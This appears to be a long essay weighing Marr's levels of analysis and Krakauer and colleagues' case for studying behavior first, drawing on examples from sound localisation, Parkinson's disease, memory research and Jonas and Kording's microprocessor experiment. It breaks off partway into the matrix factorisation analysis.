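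Marr's example from vision was a type of cell that carries signals out of the retina. Each cell responds to light in a small patch of the visual field. Light in the center of the patch excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. A researcher can find out how the cell does this by tracing its wiring. Marr explained why the patch is round and has a ring by considering the problem of finding places where the brightness of an image changes sharply. A cell with this arrangement responds weakly to uniform light and more strongly near an edge.

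Marr was making two claims here. The weaker one is that nobody fully understands an information-processing system without a computational theory of it. The stronger one is that the computational theory should come first, because researchers would usually find the algorithm more easily by studying the problem than by examining the hardware. The comparison with feathers supports only the weaker claim, since someone can agree that feathers make no sense without aerodynamics and still begin by dissecting a wing.

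### Marr's theory of the cerebellum

Marr himself had begun with the hardware, publishing a theory in 1969 of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with very regular wiring. He proposed that it is a memory for learning movements. Its large output neurons, the Purkinje cells, each receive many weak inputs and one strong input, from a climbing fiber. In Marr's theory, the climbing fiber's signal makes the cell learn the pattern of weak inputs active at that moment. He calculated that each of the 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns.

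Najafi and Medina (2013), in *Beyond "all-or-nothing" climbing fibers*, write that the theory has entered the mainstream, although researchers have argued about it for more than 40 years. One objection is that a climbing fiber seems to be either on or off, so its signal would carry too little information to teach a cell much.

Marr was also disappointed that the theory, even if right, would not help anyone program a mechanical arm. It implied that the arm would need a large, simple memory, but not why it would need one or what the memory should contain. He felt the same about the discovery of neurons that respond to the sight of a hand, because nobody could use it to write a program that detects hands. Marr moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where researchers trying to program vision had found that even detecting edges was hard, because important edges often produce no clear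 change in brightness. He then worked out the levels with Tomaso Poggio, who had been studying vision in flies.

Later work on motor learning showed that a theory built from one circuit can miss other processes behind the same behavior. In a typical experiment, people reach for a target while watching a cursor that the experimenter has rotated away from their hand's true direction, and they gradually learn to compensate. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, report that this improvement comes from several processes, including error correction, learning from reward and deliberate strategies. Together these can look like a single error-correcting process in the cerebellum, but researchers separated them by varying the instructions and feedback. According to *Interactions between sensory prediction error and task error during implicit motor learning*, deliberate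 re-aiming is fast and depends more on the prefrontal cortex, while automatic recalibration is slow and depends more on the cerebellum.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, found that the unconscious part of adaptation also has several components. They showed the cursor 1.5 seconds late, which almost abolishes automatic recalibration, and changed the rotation by only half a degree per trial, which made it hard to settle on a strategy. When they told people to reach straight for the target, the reaches were still off by 10 to 14 degrees. In a second experiment, the error was larger in people who expected their own movements to drift and smaller in people who knew about the rotation in advance. The researchers conclude that people unconsciously adjust their aim for errors they blame on their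 own bodies, and propose classifying learning processes by whether each helps choose an action or carry it out accurately.

These results partly support Marr, because researchers made progress by analyzing the task rather than the circuit. But "reduce the error" had looked like one problem, and a theorist who started from that description might well have proposed one process too. Researchers needed behavioral experiments to discover that there were several problems. Marr's theory may still be right about the cerebellum's part in solving one of them.

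### The delay between the ears

A sound from the right reaches the right ear before the left. If the source is far away, the extra distance to the left ear is roughly the width of the head, d, times the sine of the source's angle from straight ahead, θ. Dividing by the speed of sound, c, gives the delay:

delay = d × sin θ / c

If a human head is 18 centimeters wide and a sound comes from 30 degrees to the right, the sound travels an extra 9 centimeters to reach the left ear (18 times the sine of 30 degrees, which is 0.5). Sound travels at 343 meters a second, so it arrives there about 262 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. For a source directly to the right, the delay is about 525 microseconds. The true maximum is somewhat larger because sound has to bend around the head. A gerbil's head is about 3 centimeters wide, so by the same formula its longest delay is about 90 microseconds.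 A spike lasts about 1,000 microseconds, so the brain has to measure delays much shorter than its own signals.

The formula is a large part of a computational theory of how animals judge how far to the left or right a sound is. It explains why the delay is worth measuring, but not how a brain could measure it.

### Jeffress's delay lines

In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to do it. In his scheme, axons from the two ears run along a row of neurons in opposite directions. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, meaning it fires only if spikes from both ears arrive at almost the same time. Spikes take time to travel, so the axons serve as delay lines.

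Suppose there are five neurons in the row and a spike takes 100 microseconds to get from one to the next. The left ear's axon enters at neuron 1 and the right ear's at neuron 5. A sound reaches the right ear 200 microseconds before the left, which for the human head above means that it came from about 22 degrees to the right. Ignoring the time spikes take to get from the ears to the row, they arrive at these times, in microseconds after the sound reaches the right ear:

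| Neuron | Spike from left ear | Spike from right ear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 500 | 100 |
| 5 | 600 | 0 |

Only neuron 2 receives both spikes at once, so only neuron 2 fires. If the sound had come from straight ahead, the spikes would have met at neuron 3. The row converts a time difference into a position, so the rest of the brain can tell where the sound came from by which neuron is most active.

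Barn owls can catch mice in complete darkness by listening. In the 1980s, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found a circuit like Jeffress's in the owl's brainstem. Axons carrying signals from the two ears enter a cluster of neurons from opposite sides, and their spikes take longer to reach neurons farther from where they enter. Each neuron responds most strongly when the difference in the spikes' travel times cancels the delay between the sound's arrival at the two ears.

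Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that neuroscientists should usually study behavior before circuits, cite the owl research as a success for starting with the problem. They find it hard to imagine that recordings and anatomy alone would have produced such a rich explanation. This is plausible, because without Jeffress's idea an anatomist could have described the crossing axons in detail without realizing that it mattered how long signals took to travel along them.

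### A different solution in mammals

Many researchers expected to find the same circuit in mammals, and some early studies of cats seemed to support this. In Jeffress's scheme, the neurons' preferred delays should cover the range that the animal's head can produce. In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported that many neurons in guinea pigs preferred delays longer than the animal's head can produce. Other researchers found the same in gerbils.

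A neuron like this can still help locate a sound. Suppose its firing rises and falls with the delay, t, in a smooth wave as long as one cycle of the sound:

firing = ½ × [1 + cos(2πf(t − b))]

Here f is the sound's frequency, b is the delay at which the neuron fires most, and a result of 1 means maximum firing. In mammals, b tends to be about an eighth of a cycle. At 500 cycles a second, that is 250 microseconds. A gerbil's right ear hears a sound from the far left 90 microseconds after the left ear does, and a sound from the far right 90 microseconds before. As the source moves from far left to far right, a neuron that fires most when the right ear leads by 250 microseconds goes from about 74 to 94 percent of its maximum firing. A neuron that fires most when there is no delay would stay between 98 and 100 percent, and would respond identically to sounds from the left and the right.

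A gerbil could locate a sound by comparing the total activity of two groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain. It wouldn't need a separate neuron for each direction.

Barn owls use much higher frequencies. At 5,000 cycles a second, a cycle lasts 200 microseconds, so changing the delay by 100 microseconds takes a neuron from its strongest response to its weakest. At such frequencies, a row of neurons that prefer different delays works well. In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated the best arrangement for different head sizes and frequencies. Two groups of neurons with preferred delays outside the natural range were best for small heads and low frequencies, while a spread of preferred delays like Jeffress's was best for larger heads and higher frequencies.

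Most researchers now accept that mammals detect coincidences as owls do, but doubt that mammals have the owl's orderly delay lines. They agree less about how the brain reads out the result in mammals with large heads, including humans, or about what sets the neurons' preferred delays. In 2002, Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues blocked inhibitory signals in gerbils and found that the preferred delays moved toward zero, which suggested that precisely timed inhibition sets them. In 2015, Tom Franken, Philip Joris and colleagues recorded from inside gerbil neurons and concluded that the delays arise within the cells, from how their electrical properties interact with the signals that have just arrived.

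Jeffress's idea led some researchers to look for the wrong circuit in mammals, but it was precise enough for McAlpine and colleagues to recognize that their results didn't fit it. Harper and McAlpine then explained the difference between owls and gerbils with a computational theory of the kind Marr wanted, though they developed it after the recordings.

### Objections to putting theory first

Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski argued in the late 1980s that the levels constrain one another too much for researchers to study them separately. Many algorithms could solve any given problem, so a theorist needs facts about neurons to narrow the search. For example, owl neurons can follow the individual cycles of sounds at frequencies too high for most mammals' neurons to follow, and this helps determine which algorithm for locating sounds will work.

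Marr had already accepted that the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) also argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that each level contributes something distinct and has its own methods. These are good reasons to keep the levels, but they don't show that researchers should start at the computational level.

Poggio, who helped to create the framework, later emphasized the connections between levels. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), he recalls that the framework grew out of his work on flies with Werner Reichardt. They had argued that researchers need to study a nervous system at all levels simultaneously, a point that almost disappeared from Marr's version. Poggio also added two levels above computation, learning and evolution, because someone who knows how a system learns can reproduce its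 abilities without knowing the algorithm it learns. A colleague, Joel Leibo, objected that evolution might just be a particular learning algorithm rather than a separate level. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* (2021), Poggio went further and wrote that he did not believe the framework "strictly applies to the brain".

Another difficulty is that nobody designed the brain, so there is no specification of the problem it solves. The housefly, which Marr discussed, is a good example. Reichardt and Poggio's work suggested that much of its vision supplies a few simple signals, such as whether a surface is approaching fast enough to land on and the angle and speed of a small moving object. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly represents surfaces at all, though one might assume that vision gives it a picture of its surroundings.

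Marr considered a related objection later in *Vision* (1982). Neurons might be unable to carry out the best solution and use a "poor man's version" instead, so a theorist could waste years on the wrong theory. He thought this had probably happened with how people judge shape from shading, but he replied that the better theory was still worth having as background for discovering the cruder one. That is reasonable if the crude method approximates the ideal one, but less helpful if the animal is solving a different problem. Krakauer and colleagues describe owls and gerbils as solving the same problem, yet in behavioral tests gerbils could distinguish two directions only if they were roughly 27 degrees apart, while a barn owl can strike within a few degrees of its prey. Gerbils may not need a precise angle if they mostly need to know which way to run.

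Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, accepts that theory came first in research on the owl but calls locating sounds an "easy" problem. For a hard problem, such as recognizing objects, even stating what the brain should compute is difficult. Computer programs that learn from large datasets have also overtaken the methods Marr proposed for such problems. Pillow adds that theorists did not anticipate some major discoveries, such as grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

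Marr's methods have failed almost entirely, but Poggio points to MarrNet as an exception. This 2017 program recovers three-dimensional shapes using the intermediate sketch Marr proposed, although it learns how to do so from data. Discovering grid cells also didn't fully explain them, because researchers still had to ask what an animal uses them for. But Pillow is right that the recordings came first, and they raised a question theorists hadn't thought to ask.

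Research on locating sounds supports Marr's weaker claim. Harper and McAlpine needed the sound's frequency and the head's size to explain why preferences outside the natural range are useful, and recording the neurons alone would not have revealed that reason. The research only partly supports the stronger claim. Jeffress worked out a procedure from the problem and was right about owls, but the same reasoning failed for gerbils, and researchers needed recordings to find that out.

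## Krakauer and colleagues: the argument that neuroscience needs behavior

Krakauer and colleagues applied Marr's preference for starting with the problem to laboratory practice. They advised researchers to analyze an animal's behavior carefully before looking for the circuits behind it. They wrote when people were excited about new tools such as optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a researcher can switch them on or off with a flash.

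With such tools, a researcher can show that a circuit is necessary for a behavior (silencing the circuit stops it) or sufficient for it (stimulating the circuit produces it). Krakauer and colleagues accept that these experiments identify causes, but deny that the experiments explain how the brain produces the behavior. They write in their abstract that "behavioral work provides understanding, whereas neural interventions test causality". They call for a more pluralistic neuroscience that includes both, though they think behavioral work should usually come first.

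They use "behavioral work" to mean more than watching animals. John Krakauer, who studies how people learn movements, gave an example on an April 2026 episode of The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 339*). Researchers can describe someone's progress at a task with a learning rate (roughly how much the person corrects after each error) and a retention factor (roughly how much of the correction lasts). They can then look for neural activity that corresponds to each number.

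### Causing a behavior and explaining it

Part of the argument is that neural activity and behavior don't match up one to one. The same neuron in the motor cortex may be active when a person points, makes a fist or moves the whole arm. Different circuits can also produce the same behavior. And a laboratory task may force neurons to do something they never do in nature, in which case researchers may not learn what the neurons normally do, just as someone who hammers in a nail with a phone doesn't learn what phones are for.

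If silencing a circuit stops a mouse from running, the circuit might set the rhythm of the legs, keep the mouse balanced or just keep it alert. If stimulating the circuit makes the mouse run, its brain may still have several other ways to start a run. Krakauer and colleagues add that someone could know the necessary and sufficient conditions for a behavior and still not know the rules for programming a robot to do it. Marr had been disappointed with his own theory of the cerebellum for much the same reason.

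This is a good argument against stopping after one successful intervention, but behavioral data have the same weakness. Several procedures can produce the same behavior, and Krakauer himself said in 2026 that neural data can help decide which one an animal uses.

Krakauer and colleagues also criticize how neuroscientists describe their results. A laboratory finds that altering a circuit changes a behavior, and correctly reports that the circuit is one of the causes. It then adds that the circuit "mediates", "regulates" or "underlies" the behavior. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs, along with "generates", "supports" and "plays a role in", because they repeat the causal result while sounding like an explanation.

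A reader can test such a sentence by replacing the verb with "is a cause of" and checking whether the sentence loses any meaning, as it sometimes does. For example, "encodes", which is on the list, adds nothing if a laboratory knows only that some neurons fire differently when a mouse runs, but it adds a good deal if the laboratory can work out the mouse's speed from their firing and has shown that other parts of the brain use that information. The list is therefore better used as a prompt to ask what a sentence means than as a set of banned words.

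### What a flock shows about emergence

Krakauer and colleagues extend Yuste's emergence argument to behavior. They argue that if circuits have properties that single neurons lack, behavior must have properties that nobody can see by recording circuits, so researchers should also study behavior directly.

Their example is a flock of birds. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds reproduced flocking in a simulation in which each bird followed a few simple rules, such as steering toward the average heading of its neighbors. Krakauer and colleagues argue that nobody could have found these rules by dissecting birds. Someone had to see a flock first and then try out rules that might produce it.

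Yuste told The Atlantic in 2017 that this criticism was wrong, and again argued for tools that record whole circuits. Krakauer answered that Yuste had only replaced "neuron" with "neural circuit" and repeated the mistake.

Later research on starlings gives Yuste some support. In 2008, physicists in Italy published an analysis of the three-dimensional positions of individual birds in large flocks over Rome. They found that each bird responds to its nearest six or seven neighbors, however far away they are, whereas Reynolds's simulated birds responded to all neighbors within a fixed distance. To discover this, the physicists needed to measure many birds at once, but they also needed to know that flocking was what they had to explain, and they had Reynolds's kind of rule to test. The flocking example is therefore an argument against studying parts in isolation, but not against recording many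 parts together while the whole animal behaves.

### Mirror neurons

In 1992, Giuseppe di Pellegrino, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues described neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys, an area that helps prepare movements. Some fired both when a monkey performed an action, such as picking up food, and when it watched a person do the same. Researchers later named these mirror neurons.

Many scientists inferred that these neurons let a monkey understand what others are doing. When the monkey acts, the neurons' firing accompanies its own intention. They reasoned that if the same neurons fire while it watches someone else act, it must be recognizing the same intention in that person. Others extended the idea to empathy, language and autism in humans.

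Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent evidence that the monkeys understood anything. The researchers used actions to make neurons fire, but they didn't test a hypothesis about the monkeys' behavior. For instance, they could have let a monkey watch a person begin to reach for either food or a toy, and rewarded it for predicting which. If the monkey predicted well, they could have checked whether its mirror neurons fired differently when it was wrong, and whether silencing them made its predictions worse. Without a test like this, the firing may have a simpler explanation, such as that a monkey that sees someone pick up food is getting ready to pick some up itself.

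More recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because the missing measurement was behavioral. Krakauer and colleagues also cite a review of patients with brain damage that found no support for the idea that people understand actions through mirror neurons.

The second mistake they identify is saying that the neurons themselves "understand". Philosophers call this the mereological fallacy: attributing to a part something that is true only of the whole. On The Jim Rutt Show, Krakauer gave the example of patients with a severed spinal cord, who may pull a foot away from a pin without feeling anything. Nobody would say that the foot felt pain. He added that neuroscientists don't say the motor cortex moves, yet they freely use psychological words such as "representation" for what neurons do.

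The complaint about language matters less than the lack of a test. A careful writer could avoid the fallacy by saying that mirror neurons help the monkey to understand, but there would still be no evidence that the monkey understands. Krakauer said in 2026 that mirror neurons had largely gone out of fashion. A friend at a cognitive science journal had told him that, at their peak, a third to a half of the papers it received were about mirror neurons.

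### Why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that release dopamine, and patients move more slowly, a symptom called bradykinesia. Drugs that raise dopamine levels speed up their movements for a while. Krakauer and colleagues point out that these findings identify dopamine loss as a cause of the slowness but don't explain why it has that effect.

In 2007, Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested two explanations for the patients' slowness. Patients might slow down to avoid missing their targets, or they might be able to move quickly and accurately but be less willing to make the effort. Seven patients and seven healthy people of similar age reached for targets at various distances without seeing their hands. They repeated each combination of distance and required speed until they had made 20 movements within the required speed range. This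 let the researchers compare the two groups' accuracy at the same speed.

The patients were just as accurate as the healthy people, which counts against the first explanation. But they needed more attempts, and the difference was larger for movements that took more energy because they required sharper acceleration and braking. The researchers concluded that patients unconsciously give too much weight to effort. They suggested that dopamine normally supplies a "motor motivation" to move quickly.

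Joshua Dudman's laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus then published a comparable experiment in mice in 2015. The mice had to put more or less effort into a movement to earn a reward. The researchers recorded from the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine lost in Parkinson's disease. The firing of some neurons there varied with the vigor of the movement, meaning its speed and size. As the mice gradually lost dopamine, their movements became less vigorous and this neural signal deteriorated. A drug that the body converts into dopamine improved both. When the researchers suppressed activity in the striatum during a movement, the movement became less vigorous.

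The mouse experiments were standard interventions, but Krakauer and colleagues say that researchers need the earlier human study to interpret them fully. Their claim has some merit, because theories of the striatum and neighboring structures had concentrated on why patients have trouble starting a movement, and the human study directed attention to how fast they move once they start. In their review *The basal ganglia*, Dudman and Krakauer later argued that these structures are critical for setting the vigor of movements.

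Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, challenge the explanation based on effort because very slow movements use more energy, as the muscles work for longer. Patients are also slow to relax their grip, which wastes energy. Herz and Brown offer another explanation for the extra attempts. If patients' speeds vary at random around a lower average, they will eventually make 20 fast movements however willing they are. The 2007 team looked for a lower average in its data and did not find one, but Herz and Brown doubt that a severely affected patient off medication could have reached the required speeds at all. They suggest that patients have a general difficulty switching between holding still and moving.

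Another experiment, *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed* (2015), used the threat of mild electric shocks to motivate people. Patients moved 8 to 9 percent faster, and healthy people 13 to 15 percent faster. Motivation evidently affects patients' speed, but it did not speed them up more than healthy people, so the result is poor evidence that patients are slow because they lack motivation.

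Behavioral work alone could not explain how dopamine has its effect. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, trained mice to press a lever for water. Destroying the dopamine neurons on the side of the brain that controls the pressing limb made the presses slower and smaller, though the mice still wanted the water. But silencing dopamine neurons with light for two seconds, or exciting them for one, did not change the presses. The drug levodopa restored vigorous presses by raising the overall level of dopamine, without restoring its rapid fluctuations. Vigorous movement therefore seems to require a steady supply of dopamine rather than a pulse that sets the strength of each movement.

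When Krakauer told The Jim Rutt Show that patients move slowly because they want to, he stated the 2007 conclusion with more confidence than the later evidence allows. The finding that patients are as accurate as healthy people has held up better, since several other studies agree with it. The example still shows the value of behavioral experiments, partly because most of Herz and Brown's objections to the 2007 conclusion also come from such experiments.

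### Bickle's defense of explanation by intervention

The philosopher John Bickle argues that interventions on molecules can explain behavior directly. Krakauer and colleagues cite his earlier work as an example of this view, which they oppose. Bickle (2021) defends it in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* with experiments on CREB, a protein that switches genes on and off. He was answering two other philosophers, William Bechtel and Carl Craver, but his defense also applies to Krakauer and colleagues' objection.

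Mice that lacked the main forms of CREB could learn a task and remember it for a short time, but their long-term memory was poor. Sheena Josselyn, Alcino Silva and colleagues then used a virus to raise CREB in about 15 percent of the neurons in part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They taught the mice to associate a tone with a shock. When the mice later recalled the association, the neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as their neighbors to be active. In a later experiment, researchers killed the neurons with extra CREB after the training, and the mice lost the fear memory. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no such effect.

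Bickle concludes that the molecular pathways within and between neurons "suffice" to explain such behavior. He doesn't deny that circuits exist, but he thinks this explanation doesn't have to mention them. As evidence, he notes that the scientists wrote about linking molecules to memory without mentioning the levels in between. He quotes a sentence saying that a molecule called PKA "plays a role in the consolidation of long-term memory". Krakauer and colleagues include "plays a role in" on their list of filler verbs, so to them the sentence Bickle treats as an explanation only restates a causal result.

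The experiments explain why certain neurons and not others became part of a memory, which nobody could have learned from behavior. They don't explain how those neurons store the association between tone and shock, or how the tone makes a mouse freeze. They also relied on a distinction between short-term and long-term memory that researchers draw by testing behavior.

Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022), in *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, are more cautious. They praise reductionism's record but concede that manipulating one component at a time can miss important parts of a complex system. They now favor experiments that alter a molecule in particular cells while tracking both circuits and behavior. This is fairly close to the pluralism Krakauer and colleagues asked for, although Bickle and colleagues don't give behavior priority.

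### Do neuroscientists neglect behavior?

Krakauer and colleagues complain that many papers add behavior as an afterthought. Asif Ghazanfar, a coauthor, told The Atlantic that journals reject behavioral studies for "not having enough neuro". Marina Picciotto, then editor of the Journal of Neuroscience, replied that a study that only describes behavior probably belongs in a psychology journal, but one that leads to hypotheses about circuits is relevant to neuroscience.

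In a comment on Kim and Lopes's *Does modern neuroscience really help us understand behavior?*, an essay supporting the paper, Johns Hopkins neuroscientist Benjamin Bell doubted that neuroscience neglects behavior. He wrote that much of the field already studies a behavior carefully, then disturbs part of the brain and looks for changes, and that sleep research consists almost entirely of such work. Danbee Kim answered that these experiments tend to treat circuits as fixed, but brains adapt when disturbed. Neither side counted papers, so it's hard to say how common the neglect is.

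### Automated measurement of behavior

Krakauer and colleagues wrote that behavioral work should be as fine-grained as neural work. Software has since made this much easier. In 2018, Alexander Mathis, Mackenzie Mathis and colleagues released DeepLabCut, which tracks an animal's paws, nose or any other visible body part in ordinary video. A person marks those parts in about 200 frames, and a neural network learns to find them in the rest about as accurately as a human would. By 2024, the same group had trained models that could track more than 45 species without anyone marking new frames.

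Other programs divide the movement into units. MoSeq, which Alexander Wiltschko, Sandeep Robert Datta and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a depth camera to film a mouse and searches for recurring patterns of motion, which typically last a few tenths of a second. The researchers, who later called these patterns syllables, don't specify them in advance. MoSeq detected abnormal movement in mice with one copy of a certain mutation, though earlier observers had taken these mice to be normal. In 2023 the same laboratory triggered the release of dopamine whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable, and the mouse began to use that syllable more often.

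Some researchers had proposed automated measurement of this kind before 2017, and Krakauer and colleagues were skeptical. They predicted that collecting huge behavioral datasets "blindly" and applying machine learning would not reveal what a behavior is for, how it develops or why it evolved. They did not object to tracking itself, which contributed to one of their own examples. Electric fish find prey in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. For years, researchers studied the fish by distorting the field across the whole body. Automatic tracking of hunting fish later helped to show that prey distort only a small patch of the field, and that the fish treat wider distortions as signals from other fish. When researchers imitated the smaller distortions that prey cause, they found a filtering system in the brain that they had missed.

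MoSeq's results show that the prediction was too pessimistic about finding the components of behavior, since a program can discover units and differences that trained observers overlook. But the prediction was right about function, because a syllable is a pattern of motion, and identifying one doesn't reveal whether the mouse is searching for food or trying to escape. Larval zebrafish turn both eyes inward only when they detect prey, so an experimenter can tell from the eyes whether a fish is treating a simulated target as prey. A tracker can measure the angle of the eyes, but researchers learned what it meant by studying fish as they hunted. Measuring behavior in more detail can therefore leave researchers with a large dataset they don't know how to interpret, just as recording more neurons can.

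### Does behavior have to come first?

In several cases, researchers learned something about behavior by starting with neurons. For example, stimulating AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus makes a well-fed mouse eat greedily. In 2015, Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded these neurons in hungry mice and found that they quiet down within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, usually before the first bite. The stimulation results had made it natural to assume that the neurons stay active during eating. The recordings raised the question of what keeps a mouse eating after these neurons go quiet, which few people watching mice eat would have thought to ask. A year later, the same laboratory stimulated the neurons and stopped before giving the mice food. The mice still ate more, so the earlier activity evidently had a lasting effect.

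The hunger research supports half of the 2017 paper's argument and counts against the other half. As Krakauer and colleagues would expect, showing that AgRP neurons are sufficient for eating had misled researchers about how the neurons work. But researchers corrected the mistake with a recording rather than an analysis of behavior.

In another case, from memory research, researchers predicted a change in behavior from what they knew about a molecule. If a mouse explores one cage and then another five hours later, and afterward gets a shock in the second cage, it also freezes in the first. If the visits are a week apart, it freezes only in the second. According to Bickle and colleagues, the researchers knew that a protein called CCR5 makes neurons less excitable and suspected that it closes the period in which the two memories can become linked. When they tested mice without CCR5, the mice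 linked visits a week apart.

Studies of movement are less clear-cut. Neuroscience News' *Learning How The Brain Controls Movement* reports that a pathway in the striatum long regarded as a brake on movement can also speed it up in mice. This finding corrected an idea about the circuit but didn't reveal a new behavior. *Dopamine neuron activity encodes the length of upcoming contralateral movement sequences* (2024) points to a neglected aspect of vigor, the number of movements in a sequence, but notes that researchers already knew Parkinson's disease affects it.

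Krakauer told The Atlantic in 2017 that "You've got to do the behavior first", a stricter claim than the paper's, which was qualified with "in most cases". On The Jim Rutt Show, he still preferred to start with the goal of a behavior, then study the procedure that achieves it, and then the neurons. He said he knew of few good examples of working in the reverse order. He welcomed better tracking and wireless electrodes, which let researchers record from animals that move more naturally, and thought detailed neural data was very useful as a library to consult once somebody has a hypothesis. He also went further than the paper and suggested that some behaviors may never have a satisfying explanation in terms of neurons. Krakauer said a doctor can draw the circuit for the knee-jerk reflex on a whiteboard, but he could not imagine an equivalent diagram for understanding the word "justice".

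The argument is too strong if it means that laboratories must always study behavior before they record neurons. That order makes sense for a laboratory that has no idea which of a million neurons to record, but Chen and Knight would have gained little by waiting for a better theory of eating. The requirement for evidence is much harder to dispute. A laboratory that says a circuit explains a behavior needs an account of what the animal is doing and an experiment that could have shown the account to be wrong, whether it does that work before or after it records the neurons.

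## The microprocessor experiment of Jonas and Kording

Krakauer and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who had studied a computer chip that engineers understand completely to see whether popular methods from neuroscience would reveal how it works. The methods mostly failed to do so. According to Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, more than 80,000 people had viewed a draft by the time the study appeared in January 2017. Kording said that many loved it and many hated it.

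### From a tale to an experiment

Neuroscientists had imagined such a study before. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) described a group of neuroscientists who come across a computer and try to find out how it works. One attaches electrodes to the circuit board and finds that the voltage near the disk controller rises when the computer reads its disk. Others build a heat camera, map which parts warm up during which tasks, and discover a "network" of parts that warm up together. Another records from a single point in the processor that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that this must be a number area. The last collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones that show no picture have damaged video cards.

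These imaginary scientists can even diagnose a broken disk controller from their heat maps, but Brown doubts that they understand the computer. Brown argues that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanism, as engineers have in circuit theory, and that experimenters need enough training in modeling to use it. However, Brown invented the scientists' results, as Lazebnik did in the radio story, whereas Jonas and Kording actually ran their analyses.

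Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot acid, photographed the silicon in 72 tiles and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, much as connectome researchers trace neurons. (A transistor is an electronic switch with three terminals. The voltage on one controls the current between the other two.) The group then wrote a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors" and simulated ten seconds of each.

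They also knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which each store one byte. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic unit, which contains an adder made up of one-bit adders. These are built from logic gates, and each gate is built from a few transistors. A successful method would lead a researcher toward this hierarchy.

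The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It has only one type of transistor, nothing in it happens at random, and an experimenter can observe or alter any part of the simulation.

### The seven analyses

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. They took an algorithm for connectomes, which sorts cells into types by what they connect to and how far away their partners are, and applied it to the part of the chip that contains three registers. Transistors of one type held a value from one clock tick to the next. Two other types mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but a researcher would be wrong to take them for different kinds of cell, since all the transistors are physically alike. The groups also don't show how the chip adds two numbers or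 decodes an instruction.

Next came lesions. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. It stopped two games for 200 transistors and only one game for 186. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them is probably off by one.)

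No transistor in the chip is specialized for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. A researcher who didn't know this might report finding transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Presumably some games still started with a broken circuit because they didn't need it before the first frame, though a fourth game might have needed it.

Neuroscientists also look for neurons that are tuned to a stimulus, meaning they fire most at a particular value of it. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show as examples has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the transistors' activity changed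 from one stage of the game to another.

They then looked for transistors that switch together in a sample of 64. A model that treated the transistors as independent was very poor at predicting how many would switch at once, even though most pairs had almost no correlation. Researchers have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across the group in living neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. But the chip's very simple interactions also produce this pattern, so researchers can infer little from it about what kind of interactions a system has.

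Electrodes in the brain often pick up the combined activity of many nearby neurons, called the local field potential. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged the transistor switching within small regions of the chip. The averages looked a lot like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportion that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. Others treat such rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip their frequencies were by-products of the computation and revealed little about where information was going.

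Granger causality is a method for inferring influence from recordings alone. A researcher predicts one region's activity from its own recent past, then adds the recent past of a second region. If the prediction improves, the second region is said to "Granger-cause" the first. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the remaining regions, with 20 past time steps. It correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. It wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong, and during Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

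Finally, they used all 3,510 transistors at once. Matrix factorization is a form of dimensionality reduction that approximates a large table of activity, X, as the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ W × H

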